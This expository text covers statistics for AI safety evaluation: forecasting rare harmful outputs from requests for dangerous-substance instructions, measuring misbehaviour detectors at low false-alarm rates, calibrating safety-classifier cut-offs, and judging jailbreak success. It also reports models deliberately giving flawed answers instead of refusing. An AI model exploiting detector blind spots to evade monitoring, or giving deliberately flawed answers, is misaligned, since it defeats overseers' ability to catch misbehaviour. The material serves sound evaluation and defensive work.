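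To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests at a time to forecast the share of requests above thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. They included only cases where a test set of that size would be expected to contain fewer than one request above the threshold. In most experiments, the behaviour was producing a specific harmful keyword, whose probability they could read directly from the model. They compared the method with one that fits a log-normal distribution to all the requests.

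| forecast of the share above a threshold | Gumbel method | log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| harmful keywords, 100 requests | 0.84 | 3.31 |
| harmful keywords, 1,000 requests | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| misaligned multiple-choice answers | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The numbers are average errors in powers of ten, so 0.76 is a factor of about 6 and 4.04 is a factor of about 11,000. The log-normal method does badly because it is fitted mostly to ordinary queries, and a modest error in the extreme rates becomes a huge error in the share above a threshold.

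An error of a factor of 6 is small for such a long extrapolation, but it matters if the forecast is close to the limit. In the example, the forecast is 8 in 100,000, but the true rate could easily be 50 in 100,000. The published method gives no confidence interval, so a developer who needs an upper bound would have to compute one, for instance by repeating the fit on resampled queries.

Most evaluators can't read the probability of a behaviour directly, so they estimate it by sampling outputs. Jones and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku with 10,000 queries and 100 outputs per query, or 500 where the behaviour was very rare. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest rate would exceed 0.5. The ten highest measured rates are partly high by chance, so they would tend to fall if measured again, an effect known as regression towards the mean. If 1,000 queries all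 had a true rate of 0.01, 100 outputs from each would typically give top-ten rates of 0.04 to 0.06. A curve fitted to those rates would wrongly predict that some queries have even higher rates. Drawing fresh outputs for the top queries before fitting the curve would reduce this error.

The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for query sets up to a thousand times larger than the test set, but the queries were always of the same kind. They note that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new uses for it. A low share of queries above the threshold may also be the wrong requirement for a catastrophic behaviour. If each of 500,000 queries had a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, none would come near the threshold, but the behaviour would almost certainly occur at least once.

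### Detectors with few false alarms

A detector that monitors a deployed model raises an alarm when a response's score reaches the cut-off. Misbehaviour is usually rare, so the false positive rate has to be low. Among a million responses, a rate of 0.1 percent means about 1,000 false alarms. If 100 of the responses are actual misbehaviour and the detector catches 22 of them, reviewers will find about one real case in every 46 alarms.

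AUROC averages over all false alarm rates, including many that nobody would accept. If the scores of positives and negatives are normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with AUROC $A$ catches a share

$$\text{detection rate} = \Phi\bigl(\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(A)-z_\alpha\bigr)$$

of the positives at false alarm rate $\alpha$, where $z_\alpha$ is 2.33 for 1 percent and 3.09 for 0.1 percent.

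| AUROC | detection rate at 1% false alarms | at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% |

With other score distributions, the range of detection rates is much wider. If 90 percent of positives score above every negative and the rest get random scores, the AUROC is 0.95 and the detection rate at a 0.1 percent false positive rate is 90 percent. If every positive scores above 95 percent of the negatives but below the other 5 percent, the AUROC is still 0.95, but the detection rate is zero.

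A 2025 forum post proposed that people who build detectors of misaligned behaviour should report detection rates at fixed, low false alarm rates, and plot ROC curves with logarithmic axes so that this range is visible. The idea came from research on privacy attacks. An attack that reliably exposes one person in 1,000 and does no better than guessing on everyone else is a serious threat, but its AUROC is barely above 0.5.

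A test set with 1,000 negatives is too small to set the cut-off reliably at a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, because it contains only about one false alarm, so a single item determines the cut-off. If the evaluator puts the cut-off at the highest negative score, the share of new negatives that would reach it averages 0.1 percent, with a 95 percent range of 0.003 to 0.37 percent. For the detector with an AUROC of 0.95 and normally distributed scores, that range corresponds to true detection rates from 4 to 36 percent.

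An interval for the detection rate at a 0.1 percent false alarm rate has to include this uncertainty. With $P$ positives, $N$ negatives and a detection rate of $D$,

$$\text{Var}(D) \approx \frac{D(1-D)}{P} + g^2\,\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{N},$$

where $g$ is the slope of the ROC curve at $\alpha$. The first term is the usual binomial variance, and the second comes from the cut-off. Low false alarm rates tend to be on the steep part of the curve. Here $g$ is about 88, so a change of 0.1 percentage points in the false alarm rate moves the detection rate by roughly 9 points. The table is for 100 positives and a detection rate of 22 percent.

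| negatives used to set the cut-off | standard error | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.098 | 3 to 41% |
| 10,000 | 0.050 | 12 to 32% |
| 100,000 | 0.043 | 14 to 31% |
| cut-off treated as known | 0.042 | 14 to 30% |

The first row is only approximate because the formula works poorly when a single negative determines the cut-off. A bootstrap should recompute the cut-off in every resample, but it also works poorly in this case because the highest negative is missing from 37 percent of resamples and no resample can contain a higher one.

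A simpler approach is to choose the cut-off on one set of items and test it on another. The evaluator can then report separate intervals for the detection rate and the false alarm rate at that cut-off. To show that the false alarm rate is below 0.1 percent, the evaluator needs about 3,000 new negatives with no false alarms, by the $3/n$ rule. Showing that it is below 0.001 percent, a level used in the privacy research, takes about 300,000. Collecting that many can be feasible because ordinary responses are often easy to collect, but near-duplicates add less information than independent responses. With only 1,000 negatives, the detection rate at a 1 percent false alarm rate is more informative than at 0.1 percent, because about ten negatives score above the cut-off instead of one.

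### Checking the cut-off and the label

A poor result at a cut-off can come from bad ranking or from a badly placed cut-off. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) separates these causes for 14 open models that judge whether a pictured scene makes a request unsafe. One model, Qwen3.5-2B, gave an 8.5 percent probability of "unsafe" to a request for tips on photographing trains from above a rail yard, and 26.9 percent to the same request from someone standing on the track. It ranked the two scenes correctly but called both safe, because both probabilities were below its 50 percent cut-off.

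On the benchmark with that example, this model had an AUROC of 0.859 but labelled only 69.8 percent of cases correctly, averaged over the two classes. If the scores in each class were normally distributed with equal spread, the best cut-off would give about 78 percent. Moving the cut-off might recover much of that difference, so it is a better first step than retraining the model to rank better.

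Barrios and Barrios also choose the best cut-off on half of the groups of related scenes and score it on the other half, to avoid rewarding a lucky choice. Their bootstrap keeps the two scenes of each pair together. They fixed each analysis and its expected result in advance, and they report the expectations that failed.

Another cut-off needs no labels because it is set at the average score of a batch of scenes. On the same benchmark, it recovered a median of 66 percent of the accuracy lost to bad cut-offs when half the scenes were unsafe, but only 31 percent when one in ten was. A developer who tunes a cut-off on a balanced test set should therefore check it at the share of unsafe scenes expected in use.

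Even a well-placed cut-off is of little use if the labels measure something other than safety. In that benchmark, unsafe photographs tended to be larger. A rule based only on whether the longest side exceeded 640 pixels was right 82.3 percent of the time (95 percent interval 78.9 to 85.5), which matched or beat six of seven commercial models. More test cases would have narrowed that interval without revealing the problem.

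The result of a jailbreak test, which uses prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, depends on what counts as a success. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) count a response as a success only if its instructions would work. Their system checks each step against web sources and gives a score from 0 to 1, with anything above 0.25 counted as a success. On three of four public benchmarks, it rejected 22 to 51 percent of the sampled responses that had earlier been labelled successes.

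Differences that large can reverse a decision. If a model had 60 successes in 100 attempts and the limit were 50, rejecting 22 percent of the successes would leave about 47, and rejecting 51 percent would leave about 29. A developer should not choose a stricter definition of success just because the model then passes. Wu and colleagues present their definition as an addition to tests of refusal, because a model that tries to help with an attack has broken its policy even if its instructions are wrong. Rechecking only the successes can lower the count but not raise it, so a fair audit would also recheck some of the failures.

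The stricter judge also makes mistakes. Wu and colleagues tested it on 154 responses from models that gave deliberately flawed answers instead of refusing. It called 42 percent of them successes (Wilson interval 35 to 50 percent), while five other methods called 57 to 96 percent of them successes. Its threshold of 0.25 is also a level on the scoring scale, meaning "minimally actionable". Responses that score exactly 0.25 count as failures, so a careful report would also give the count with them as successes.
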